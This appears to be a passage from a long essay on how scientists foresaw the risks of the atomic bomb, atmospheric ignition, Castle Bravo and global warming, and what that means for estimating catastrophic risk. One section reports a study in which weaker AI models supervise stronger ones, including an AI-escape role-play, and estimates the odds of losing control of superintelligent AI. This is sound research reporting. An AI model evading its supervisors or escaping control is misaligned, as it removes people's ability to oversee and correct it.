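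Einstein's letter is dated 2 August 1939. Alexander Sachs, an adviser to Roosevelt, presented the case to him that autumn, and Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. On 1 November the committee sent the President a report that mentioned both atomic power and an atomic bomb, which put the possibility on record at the highest level of government.

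Very little happened next. The committee's first money, $6,000 from the Army and Navy, arrived in February 1940. By November 1941 officials had approved 16 projects for a total of about $300,000, while the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars. Einstein and Szilard's letter to Roosevelt came about six months before Frisch and Peierls's calculation, so they could not tell him that a few kilograms of the right isotope might be enough for a bomb. By about 1941, American officials had concluded that reactors were probably feasible but that bombs would take too much effort to build for the current war.

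Wellerstein doubts that the letter affected the date of the bomb. He told Grace that some other part of the government, such as the Naval Research Laboratory, would have set up a similar committee without it. He acknowledges that this is speculative, and that the committee may have kept some scientists from moving to other war work. Grace's finding about the committee supports him, and so do the spending figures. Szilard had persuaded a president to take an interest, but that interest brought less than a third of a million dollars in funding over two years.

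### Oliphant's visit

The change came from Britain. When the MAUD Committee's report reached Washington in the summer of 1941, Briggs filed it away without showing it to the American scientists, according to Ord. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He told Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, about the British results, and they both pressed for action.

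Smyth, who had served on the enlarged uranium committee, gave a less dramatic account. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American war research, and his colleague James Conant saw a draft of the British report informally that summer, and Conant received the official copy on 3 October. Smyth treated Oliphant's visit as one of several prompts, along with new measurements and a visit to England by two American scientists. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Bush and Conant could have seen the draft while the physicists reviewing the question for the National Academy of Sciences had not. Keeping it from those physicists at least made the Academy's favourable review in November an independent check on the British conclusion.

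Bush presented the British findings to Roosevelt that autumn and took control of the work away from Briggs's committee. The government decided on a larger programme in December 1941, and the army took over in 1942. Ord divides the American effort into two periods of about three years each. The government spent only $15 million in the first, up to September 1942, and about $1.8 billion in the second. It had approved about $300,000 by November 1941, so it must have spent nearly all of the $15 million after the British results reached Washington.

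Ord thinks the United States would very probably not have had a bomb during the war without the British. If so, a great deal depended on a few people passing on a calculation. Frisch and Peierls had finished the calculation by March 1940, but the American government did not act on it seriously until 21 months later, after the work of a British committee and a transatlantic visit. Wellerstein gives Bush most of the credit because Bush alone had both the power and the will to turn a small research effort into a production programme.

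### What the scientists could and could not influence

When Bush briefed Roosevelt on the MAUD report, he mentioned that British scientists also advised on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt decided against this and limited discussion of policy to himself, the Vice-President, the Secretary of War, the army's Chief of Staff, Bush and Conant. Bush then told the project's scientists not to consider, discuss or suggest policy. Ord reports that Bush's diaries show he wanted to silence Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who had led the Academy's review. Ord considers the instruction a large mistake because the scientists were thinking much harder than the politicians about the bomb's consequences.

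Bohr's fame let him get round the secrecy for a while. He urged Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and negotiate joint control before an arms race began. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of attempts to control the bomb between 1944 and 1951, notes that Bohr said nothing specific about inspections or what would happen to existing weapons. Churchill rejected the idea and said that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

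Historians differ on how Roosevelt took Bohr's suggestion of an approach to Moscow. Ord writes that Bohr convinced him. Zaidi and Dafoe say that Bohr only thought he had, and that the main effect was to make the President wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. Their account is more convincing, because Roosevelt was known for avoiding disagreement face to face and the Americans never made the approach. The secret that Churchill was protecting had already leaked. John Cairncross, a British official spying for the Soviet Union, had sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, around the time American scientists learned of its contents.

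The scientists became more insistent in 1945. In June a group at the Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, submitted the Franck Report, which proposed that the United States demonstrate the bomb before using it on Japan. The government's scientific panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton considered ways to stage a demonstration and rejected them all, writing that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

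Szilard then organised a petition, signed by him and 69 others, asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the full terms, and to weigh the danger of an arms race. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Oppenheimer talked Teller out of collecting signatures at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure. At the Oak Ridge uranium plant, the military stopped the petition from circulating because it implied that a usable weapon existed. Many employees there could not have signed it anyway because they did not know they were helping to make a bomb.

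The petition went through official channels to General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, who did not forward it to the Secretary of War until August. An assistant filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it. Ord instead blames James Byrnes, the incoming Secretary of State. According to the museum's account, Byrnes had refused to pass on an earlier memorandum that Szilard gave him in the spring, which may explain the discrepancy. Szilard recalled Byrnes telling him that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

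Broadly, foresight gave Szilard and Bohr influence over building the bomb but little over its use. The four physicists on the panel did have a say in its use, and they recommended military use. Scientists had influence when they could help the government do something it wanted, but when they objected, they depended on officials such as Groves and Byrnes to pass the objection on.

The scientists' technical knowledge gave them no special insight into whether Japan would surrender. Teller argued that using the bomb on the people of a Japanese city might help to prevent a nuclear war by showing how terrible the weapon was. Most of the scientists expected the opposite, that using it once would set a precedent for using it again.

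They had a better basis for predicting how long the American monopoly would last, because that depended on physics and industry. In September 1944 Bush and Conant wrote that other countries could catch up within four years. From late 1945 Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need 20 years. Truman believed Groves's estimate in early 1946, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

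### The attempt at international control

On 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima, the US government released Smyth's history of the bomb project, which cost 35 cents a copy (Arms Control Wonk, 2011). Groves had supported publication because it would justify the project's cost and make clear which facts scientists could discuss. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 translated copies. Zaidi and Dafoe say the history was especially helpful to the Soviet project, but Ord thinks spies had already supplied most of its content.

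Americans now recognised the bomb's importance, but many misunderstood it. They tended to believe in a single "atomic secret" that a spy could steal, although the basic science was public and the difficult part was industrial. About 70 percent of those polled in September 1945 opposed sharing the secret, while 90 percent thought that the United States could not keep it for long. Officials were confused too. A military plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, including reserves, to attack 17 Soviet cities, but the country had only about seven at the end of that year.

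In this atmosphere the scientists had more political influence than ever before. They gave interviews, lobbied Congress and formed organisations to campaign for international control of atomic energy. In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and the committee turned to a board of consultants. *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Lilienthal, Barnard and colleagues, 1946) lists the board's five members as Oppenheimer, three company executives and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority. Oppenheimer taught the others the physics and wrote much of the plan.

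The consultants thought inspections alone would fail, because a country could hide its intentions behind a peaceful programme. They proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a weapon. It would spread these plants across several countries, so that no country would have a great advantage if the system collapsed. Countries would run their own power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the authority would make useless for bombs by adding another isotope. The consultants admitted that a determined country could reverse this with a large effort, but their plan still relied on denaturing, which never worked as they hoped.

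Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants, and he changed their plan. He opened his speech on 14 June 1946 by offering the delegates a choice "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a rival proposal.

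| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | International ownership | Private industry, under licence or inspection | No international ownership |
| American bombs | Phased handover, details left open | Handover only in later stages | Destruction within three months |
| First step | Setting up the authority | Survey of Soviet resources | Ban on making or using bombs |
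| Violations | Reliance on openness and early warning | Swift punishment, with no veto | National laws, with the veto intact |

Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, saw why the Soviet Union would refuse Baruch's terms. Its only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its progress and of its uranium supplies, and Baruch wanted it to disclose both before the United States gave up anything important. Gromyko's terms were just as unacceptable to the Americans, who would have had to disarm first. In December the American plan won ten votes, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

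Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the proposals "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each probably have been enough. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet military weaknesses. Many American officials wanted to keep the weapon and expected to stay ahead in any race. Serious work on the proposals had started late because so few people knew about the bomb before Hiroshima, but Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better preparation would have made them succeed. Bohr's idea of approaching Stalin before the bomb existed was never tried. Since Stalin already had spies in the project, the Americans would have lost little by trying it, but it might still have failed.

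### The race with Germany

A harsher reading of the atomic scientists' record is that, because they feared a German bomb, their foresight hastened the danger they foresaw. Frisch later explained that he and Peierls had continued their work because the idea was fairly obvious and some German scientists had very probably had it too. That was only a judgement, and Ord finds it puzzling that the Allies did so little to test it, hardly spying on the German programme until after the Normandy landings of June 1944.

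By then Germany had long since lost the race. Its army had started early, but the government gave the project low priority from 1942, and German physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Einstein said in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing". On Wellerstein's account of the letter, Einstein's doing nothing might have changed very little. It would have mattered more if Frisch and Peierls had done nothing, because their work led to the British report that persuaded Bush.

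The fear of a German bomb was still reasonable in 1940. Germany had a head start, and its later spending on rockets showed that it had enough industry to attempt a bomb. Signs of the American project sped up German work slightly, but Hitler never came close to a weapon. The scientists contributed far more to an arms race with the Soviet Union, an ally that few of them had worried about when they began. Ord cites estimates that spying on the project saved the Soviet Union one to two years, and Hiroshima proved to Stalin that the investment would be worthwhile.

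Other countries would presumably have built the bomb eventually, since five had started programmes during the war. Better information could have slowed the American programme, because some of its scientists might have quit if they had known that Germany stopped trying to build a bomb in 1942. But Ord thinks that if Germany had learned that year how seriously the Americans were working on one, it would very likely have expanded its own programme.

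## The atmospheric ignition calculation and the Castle Bravo error

In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer and a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss a hydrogen bomb. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Edward Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski among those present. They hoped the heat of a fission explosion would make nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fuse together and release more energy. Teller asked what the same heat would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can also fuse. If the reaction sustained itself, one explosion might burn the whole atmosphere. The hydrogen in sea water raised the same worry about the oceans.

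Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton drove him to a lake where they could talk in secret. Compton later recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

Bethe, an authority on fusion, had meanwhile worked on the ignition problem. In a 1991 interview, published in full in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he said he had found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and had quickly convinced Teller, then Oppenheimer. Konopinski later made more thorough calculations at Los Alamos. Ord adds that ignition had looked possible only because Teller was using very conservative assumptions, which exaggerated the danger.

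### Why the air does not burn

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They compared how fast fusion heats the air at every temperature with how fast the hot air loses energy. The reaction can spread only if the heating is faster.

A nitrogen nucleus has seven positive charges, so two nitrogen nuclei repel each other 49 times as strongly as two hydrogen nuclei at the same distance. They fuse only if they collide extremely fast, which requires temperatures of billions of degrees. At those temperatures, the nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them. The electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, and the energy escapes because air is largely transparent to this radiation. The gas cools, the nuclei slow down and fusion stops.

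Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed that they react almost whenever they touch. Even with that assumption, the air in their calculation always lost energy faster than it gained it. The ratio of loss to gain, which they called the safety factor, fell as the temperature rose, reaching about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. They found this disquieting, but they had two further arguments against ignition.

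One argument was that no bomb could heat enough air. To keep the reaction going, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius to that temperature, which would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of uranium. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 60 kilograms. The other argument was that in a very large fireball, light would collide with hot electrons on its way out and carry off extra energy, a process called Compton scattering.

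In the report's summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the physicists called a chain reaction in air impossible. But on the last page they allowed for a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and they recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, did that work in 1979. They found that igniting the oceans would take 20 times as much deuterium as the oceans contain and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

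### The odds that Compton accepted

The story that the physicists put a number on the risk comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculation came out slightly lower. Later writers changed the figure. Horgan gives it as one in three million, while *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) gives three in 100,000, which is 90 times as high, and calls the story apocryphal.

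When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated Buck's figure in 1975, Bethe replied that she had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Bethe also told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations.

The 1946 report supports Bethe, because its method produces a ratio of energy loss to energy gain. Turning a ratio of 1.6 into odds would require judging how wrong the inputs might be, and nobody has produced a wartime document that does this. But "impossible" was stronger than what physicists had said earlier. Time reported that Bethe himself told a Senate committee after the war that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". According to *Manhattan Project Astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), ignition "could not be deemed impossible" before the first test. In October 1945 Teller told Enrico Fermi that the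 risk had been greater at that test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts.

By the time of the test in July 1945, the subject had become a joke, and Fermi offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant, one of the officials in charge of the project, was so stunned by the length of the flash that for a moment he thought the atmosphere had ignited. Bethe was worried about whether a component he had helped design would work.

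### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb design, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Ord gives the predicted yield as 5 megatons, equal to five million tons of TNT, while Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives it as 6 to 7 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons.

The fuel was a compound of deuterium and lithium. When a neutron hits the isotope lithium-6, it produces tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that fuses easily with deuterium. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6. The designers assumed that the rest, lithium-7, would do nothing, but fast neutrons split it too, which made more tritium and released more neutrons. Ord reports that lithium-7 contributed more energy than lithium-6.

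Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. It overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation and contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died. Ord uses the test as a warning about the ignition calculation, because the Los Alamos scientists had spent much longer on the Bravo prediction and knew more about fusion by then. Ord thinks the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation should have been below 1 percent, and he doubts that anyone could have been that sure.

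The Bravo prediction was a best estimate, while the ignition analysis used assumptions that exaggerated the danger, to test whether the conclusion still held. This difference weakens the comparison, but Bravo also had a pessimistic calculation. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history written for the Defense Department, found a message of 18 February 1954 in which the designers gave an upper limit as high as 15 megatons, to be "allowed for in safety considerations". William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had used a still higher figure of his own to set the distances for aircraft, which may have saved lives.

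Kunkle and Ristvet also dispute that the extra yield caused the contamination. The height and shape of a mushroom cloud do not depend strongly on yield, so they conclude that fallout would have reached the inhabited atolls even if the bomb had performed as designed. The winds at important heights were about 10 degrees off the forecast, which was within the normal error. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, which had designed the device, so he was not neutral, but the message is dated and on file. If he and Ristvet are right, even a perfect calculation of the yield would not have protected the islanders, because the fallout plan left too little room for an ordinary forecasting error.

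### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put the general problem into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. A safety report can supply only P(X|A). The reader wants P(X), which also includes the risk that remains if the argument contains a mistake.

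Suppose that a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a million, and that there is a 1 percent chance that its argument is flawed. Suppose also that if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is 1 percent. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000101

or about one in 9,900. The true risk is about 100 times the reported one, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Making the report's own figure smaller would hardly change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example, a physicist who put the odds of a black-hole disaster at a particle collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough for such a number to mean much.

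A 1 percent chance of a flaw is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also split A into three parts, because an argument can fail through its theory, its model or its arithmetic. The Castle Bravo error was in the model, since the designers understood nuclear physics but left out a reaction.

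The weak point of the formula is P(X|not A). Ord and colleagues concede that "we really have very little idea" what value to give it in the case of the collider. In the example above, the answer depends heavily on the guess:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 91,000 |
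| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 500,000 |

They reply by working backwards from the risk people would accept. For the collider, they imagined a limit of 1,000 expected deaths in a world of 6.5 billion people. If the chance of a flaw in the safety argument is one in 10,000, then P(X|not A), the chance of disaster given such a flaw, must be below 0.15 percent, and anyone who wants to switch the machine on should explain why it is. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the related point that when a choice about AI is unavoidable, people have to work with rough expert estimates because they have nothing better.

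This reply shifts the burden of proof without supplying the missing number, and it could seem to forbid almost any act. Ord and colleagues answer that when an act has no plausible way of destroying the world, such as dropping a pencil, not doing it is just as likely to cause a disaster. Fusion in the air was a plausible mechanism, so the formula did apply in 1942, but later evidence made P(X|not A) look small. Bethe recalled that even liquid deuterium, which the Berkeley group had expected to ignite easily, turned out to be very hard to set off with an atomic bomb, and nitrogen is far harder.

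A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. The safety report for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, relied partly on the fact that natural high-energy collisions had not destroyed the Earth or the Moon. After the machine had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They repaired the argument with other evidence and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion a year.

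Extra arguments make a conclusion more reliable if they can fail separately. The 1946 ignition report had three (radiation losses, the size of bomb required and Compton scattering), so an error in one would not necessarily have overturned its conclusion. But the same people made all three using the same physics, so the arguments were less independent than three separate studies would have been.

### Who was entitled to decide

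If Buck's account is right, Compton himself decided what risk of ending the world was acceptable. Even if Bethe's is right and there was no risk, a few physicists made that judgment on everyone's behalf, and because of wartime secrecy no outsider reviewed their work. Ord objects that they had a motive to find the bomb safe because they wanted it for their country, and that the decision arguably did not belong to one nation, let alone a handful of scientists. The German physicists had not settled a similar question about fission. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that Werner Heisenberg gave him no final answer on whether a chain reaction could spread without limit.

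*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares such decisions to a taxi ride. The driver offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising bridge, at a 1 percent risk of killing you and your family. You would refuse, which you can do because the driver asked first. In 1942 the government could not have asked the public without telling Germany about the bomb, but it could have consulted more physicists who already had clearance.

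Ord suggests two ways of doing that. A red team would have argued as strongly as possible against going ahead, including that even a tiny remaining chance was too much. A separate team would have studied the problem from scratch, to see whether it reached the same answer for the same reasons. The two methods catch different mistakes. A second team that also took lithium-7 to be inert would have confirmed the wrong yield for Castle Bravo, but a red team might have asked who had checked that assumption.

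### The "Compton constant"

In 2025, Engels, Tegmark and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that AI should have a figure like the one in Buck's story. They called it the Compton constant and defined it as the probability that people lose control of superintelligent AI. Tegmark, whose own estimate is 90 percent, wants the companies building such systems to calculate it. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", he told an interviewer, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He hopes that if several companies agreed on a method and a figure, this would create political pressure for safety rules.

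The group's paper tries one way to get such a number. The researchers had weaker AI models supervise stronger ones in four games, such as finding a hidden flaw in a computer program or stopping an AI from escaping in a role-play. They gave each model ratings like those of chess players and fitted lines showing how skill at each game rose with general ability. They then modelled a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so its overall chance of success is found by multiplying the chances for each step.

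A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent would expect to score about 91 percent. When the final system had the same advantage over the first supervisor, the best chain of supervisors succeeded 9.4 percent of the time in the escape game, 10 percent with the computer programs and 13.5 percent in Mafia, a game of hidden identities. It succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in debates, where a judge guessing at random would have been right 50 percent of the time.

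Engels and colleagues do not present these as the odds for real AI. They had to prompt the models to deceive, and describing an escape in a game is much easier than escaping. They also note that control may be at stake repeatedly. If each occasion carries a 10 percent chance of permanent failure, the chance of still being in control drops below half after the seventh.

The ignition analysis was close to a derivation from well-tested laws of electrical repulsion and radiation. Where a measurement was missing, the physicists could use the largest plausible value. No comparable law gives the chance that an AI escapes supervision, and nobody knows the worst value to assume. The fitted lines are extrapolations from existing models, and the answer can change fivefold depending on which game is judged most like the real problem. The probability also depends on what companies do, so it is not a constant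 like the energy of a nitrogen reaction.

The formula for flawed arguments also applies to high estimates of risk. If Tegmark's argument for 90 percent has an even chance of being unsound, and the risk would be 10 percent in that case, the overall risk is 50 percent. Correcting for possible mistakes therefore lowers his estimate, though it raises a one-in-a-million estimate. The corrected risk is still more than 100,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton.

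## Global warming and ozone loss: two early calculations with different political results

Physicists calculated what an atomic bomb would do before anyone had built one, but global warming and ozone loss are side effects of technologies that were already in wide use. People were burning coal and oil and buying spray cans and refrigerators. In both cases, a few scientists worked out the main effect the gases would have on the atmosphere over several decades, before anyone could measure it. Governments later phased out the chemicals that destroy ozone, while carbon dioxide emissions are still close to their highest level ever.

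### The first estimates of warming

Sunlight warms the ground, the ground gives off infrared radiation, and carbon dioxide absorbs some of that radiation before it reaches space. In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated by hand that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 5 to 6°C. He thought that burning coal might warm the planet over the coming centuries. According to the American Institute of Physics history *The Public and Climate Change* (2026), few people noticed, and the scientists who knew about the idea found it implausible.

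One of their objections was that the carbon dioxide already in the air absorbed nearly all the radiation it could, so adding more would change nothing. That is roughly true near the ground, but radiation escapes to space from the thin air much higher up. Extra carbon dioxide raises the height from which it escapes, to where the air is colder and gives off less heat. The planet then warms until the outgoing radiation balances the sunlight again. Physicists settled this only in the 1950s and 1960s.

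In 1938 the engineer Guy Callendar revived the theory that carbon dioxide warms the climate, using weather records to argue that the Northern Hemisphere was already warming. He estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would raise temperatures by 2°C. Callendar later recalled that nearly every climate expert had rejected his arguments. The experts were wrong about carbon dioxide but had some reason to doubt his evidence, because scientists now attribute much of the early twentieth-century warming to natural causes such as volcanoes and changes in the Sun.

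Neither man was trying to raise an alarm. Arrhenius looked forward to "more equable and better climates", and Callendar thought that warming would help crops and keep the glaciers away. They and their readers also expected industry to grow slowly. But over the twentieth century, population tripled and fossil fuel use per person quadrupled, so emissions rose twelvefold.

In 1958 the chemist Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide in the air on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, and he soon found that it was rising every year. The concentration went from about 314 parts per million in 1958 to about 334 in 1979. That increase added 42 billion tons of carbon to the atmosphere, a little over half of the 78 billion tons that people released by burning fossil fuels in the same period. Some scientists had assumed that the oceans would absorb almost all of this carbon, but Keeling's measurements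 showed that they did not.

In 1967, Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, at an American government laboratory, published what was probably the first sound calculation of how much carbon dioxide warms the Earth. Their computer model included both radiation and the rising of warm air, and it gave about 2.3°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide.

### How the Charney group reached 3°C

In 1979 the White House science office asked the National Academy of Sciences how much it could trust such predictions. Nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (National Research Council, 1979), estimated climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled.

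Charney's group started by estimating the extra heat from doubling carbon dioxide, which is about 4 watts for every square metre of the Earth. They trusted this figure to within 25 percent because the methods behind it agreed with laboratory measurements and satellite data. The calculation was still easy to get wrong, and another group had just arrived at 6 to 8 watts.

The Earth then warms until it sends the additional heat back to space:

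ΔT = ΔQ / λ

Here ΔT is the warming, ΔQ is the extra heating, and λ is how much more heat the Earth loses to space for each degree it warms. If only the temperature changed, λ would be about 4 watts per square metre per degree, and the warming would be 1°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which also absorbs infrared radiation. This roughly halves λ and doubles the warming to 2°C. Warming also melts snow and ice, so the surface gets darker and absorbs more sunlight. With that effect included, the group put λ at about 1.7 and the warming at 2.4°C, within a range of 1.6 to 4.5°C.

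The effect of clouds was harder to calculate, because low clouds cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, high clouds probably warm it, and nobody could work out by hand which kind would increase. The group turned to computer models of the whole atmosphere, which gave 2 to 3.5°C of warming, though it considered their treatment of clouds "one of the weakest links". It settled on 3°C with a probable error of 1.5°C either way, a wider range than the models gave. Unlike the figure for extra heating, which was derived, this range was partly expert judgement.

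Climate scientists now have a shortcut for the extra heating, which Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), used to test old forecasts. It is 5.35 times the natural logarithm of the new concentration divided by the old one. For a doubling,

5.35 × ln 2 ≈ 3.7 watts per square metre

3.7 × 0.8 ≈ 3°C

The 0.8 is the warming for each watt per square metre once water vapour, ice and clouds have responded, and it carries nearly all the uncertainty. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of carbon dioxide adds the same amount of heat. The rise from 314 to 334 parts per million added about 0.33 watts per square metre, enough to warm the Earth by roughly a quarter of a degree eventually. That was easy to lose among natural ups and downs, so nobody in 1979 could confirm the calculation from temperature measurements alone.

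| Date | Estimate by | Warming from doubled carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| 1896 | Arrhenius | 5 to 6°C |
| 1938 | Callendar | 2°C |
| 1967 | Manabe and Wetherald | about 2.3°C |
| 1979 | National Research Council | 3°C, give or take 1.5°C |
| 2021 | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | 3°C, likely 2.5 to 4°C |

The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, based its 2021 range partly on evidence that Charney's group lacked, such as decades of observed warming and better records of ancient climates. Its best estimate was the same as the group's 42 years earlier.

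The 1979 dates for carbon dioxide have proved less accurate. Charney's group estimated that the concentration would double by about 2030 if fossil fuel use kept growing by 4 percent a year. Growth of 2 percent would delay this by 15 to 20 years, and constant use would delay it until well into the twenty-second century. In the mid-2020s the air held around 425 parts per million, less than halfway from the nineteenth-century level to a doubling. The group had written that it was not competent to predict how society would work in the future, and it used the growth rates only as assumptions.

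The Charney report also predicted that warming could lag decades behind the rise in carbon dioxide because the oceans would absorb so much heat. By the time anyone noticed the warming, much more would be unavoidable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the board that had convened the study group, drew the policy conclusion in the foreword: "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

### What Exxon's scientists predicted

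Oil companies were making the same calculations. Supran and colleagues reviewed 32 internal Exxon documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's researchers. Twelve of these contained a total of 16 global temperature forecasts, dating from 1977 to 2003. Exxon's scientists produced 12 of the forecasts, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from published work.

Supran and colleagues compared each forecast with the temperatures recorded up to 2019, or up to the end of the forecast if that came sooner. They compared both the warming per decade and the warming for a given amount of extra heating. The second measure avoids penalising a good climate model for a bad guess about future emissions. They counted a forecast as consistent with the observations if the difference was within the statistical uncertainty. Between 63 and 83 percent of the forecasts met this test, depending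 on the measure and on whether several scenarios in one graph were counted separately.

A forecast with a very wide margin of error passes such a test easily, but Exxon's central forecasts were also good. They averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for 18 academic and government forecasts from the same era. Supran and colleagues also scored the forecasts on a scale where 100 percent means perfect agreement with observations and zero means no better than assuming no warming. Exxon's averaged 67 percent, and the ones its own scientists had modelled scored slightly higher.

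Two of the three researchers had given expert advice in lawsuits against fossil fuel companies, which is a reason to look closely at their work. But their sources are public, so others can repeat the comparison. A more serious limitation is that they could include only the internal documents that have become public.

The public would have learned little from Exxon's files, because the company's scientists knew about as much as academic ones, and the Charney report had been on sale since 1979. Exxon's advantage was that it could influence what people believed. Between 1979 and 1985, its scientists predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, and in 1995 the IPCC announced that it had detected a human effect. Yet in 1999 Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models" or on speculation. Exxon stood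 to lose if people believed its scientists' forecasts, whereas AI companies may profit if people believe theirs.

### Agreement about the physics, disagreement about the harm

Someone could accept the 3°C estimate and still see no need to burn less fuel. In 1980 Congress asked the National Academy for a fuller study. The committee's chair was William Nierenberg, a physicist who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography and had sat on the board that commissioned the Charney report. The committee's report, *Changing Climate*, appeared in October 1983 and kept the Charney range of 1.5 to 4.5°C.

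The committee included economists as well as natural scientists. William Nordhaus and Gary Yohe estimated future emissions and expected atmospheric carbon dioxide to double in the second half of the twenty-first century. Thomas Schelling argued that people had always moved between climates and adapted to them, and that future generations would probably be richer and better able to cope. The summary recommended more research rather than immediate limits on fossil fuels. The same month, the Environmental Protection Agency published a more urgent report, and the White House used the Academy's report to play it down.

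Historians disagree about why the summary was so calm. Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued in 2008 that Nierenberg had recast a scientific warning to suit the Reagan administration. In their account, the summary followed the economists' views and did not match the chapters on climate, and one outside reviewer, the physicist Alvin Weinberg, had objected strongly. Nicolas Nierenberg, the chairman's son, replied in 2010 with Walter and Victoria Tschinkel that the committee had reached a genuine consensus. They pointed out that its members had reviewed and approved the summary, and they found no sign that the administration had interfered.

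The two accounts are partly compatible. Committee members could have sincerely approved a summary that gave the economists' view of adaptation more weight than the climate chapters supported. Whatever Nierenberg's motives, no one could tell from the 3°C estimate whether farmers would adapt or how much people in 1983 should give up for people in 2083, and physicists had no special expertise on either question.

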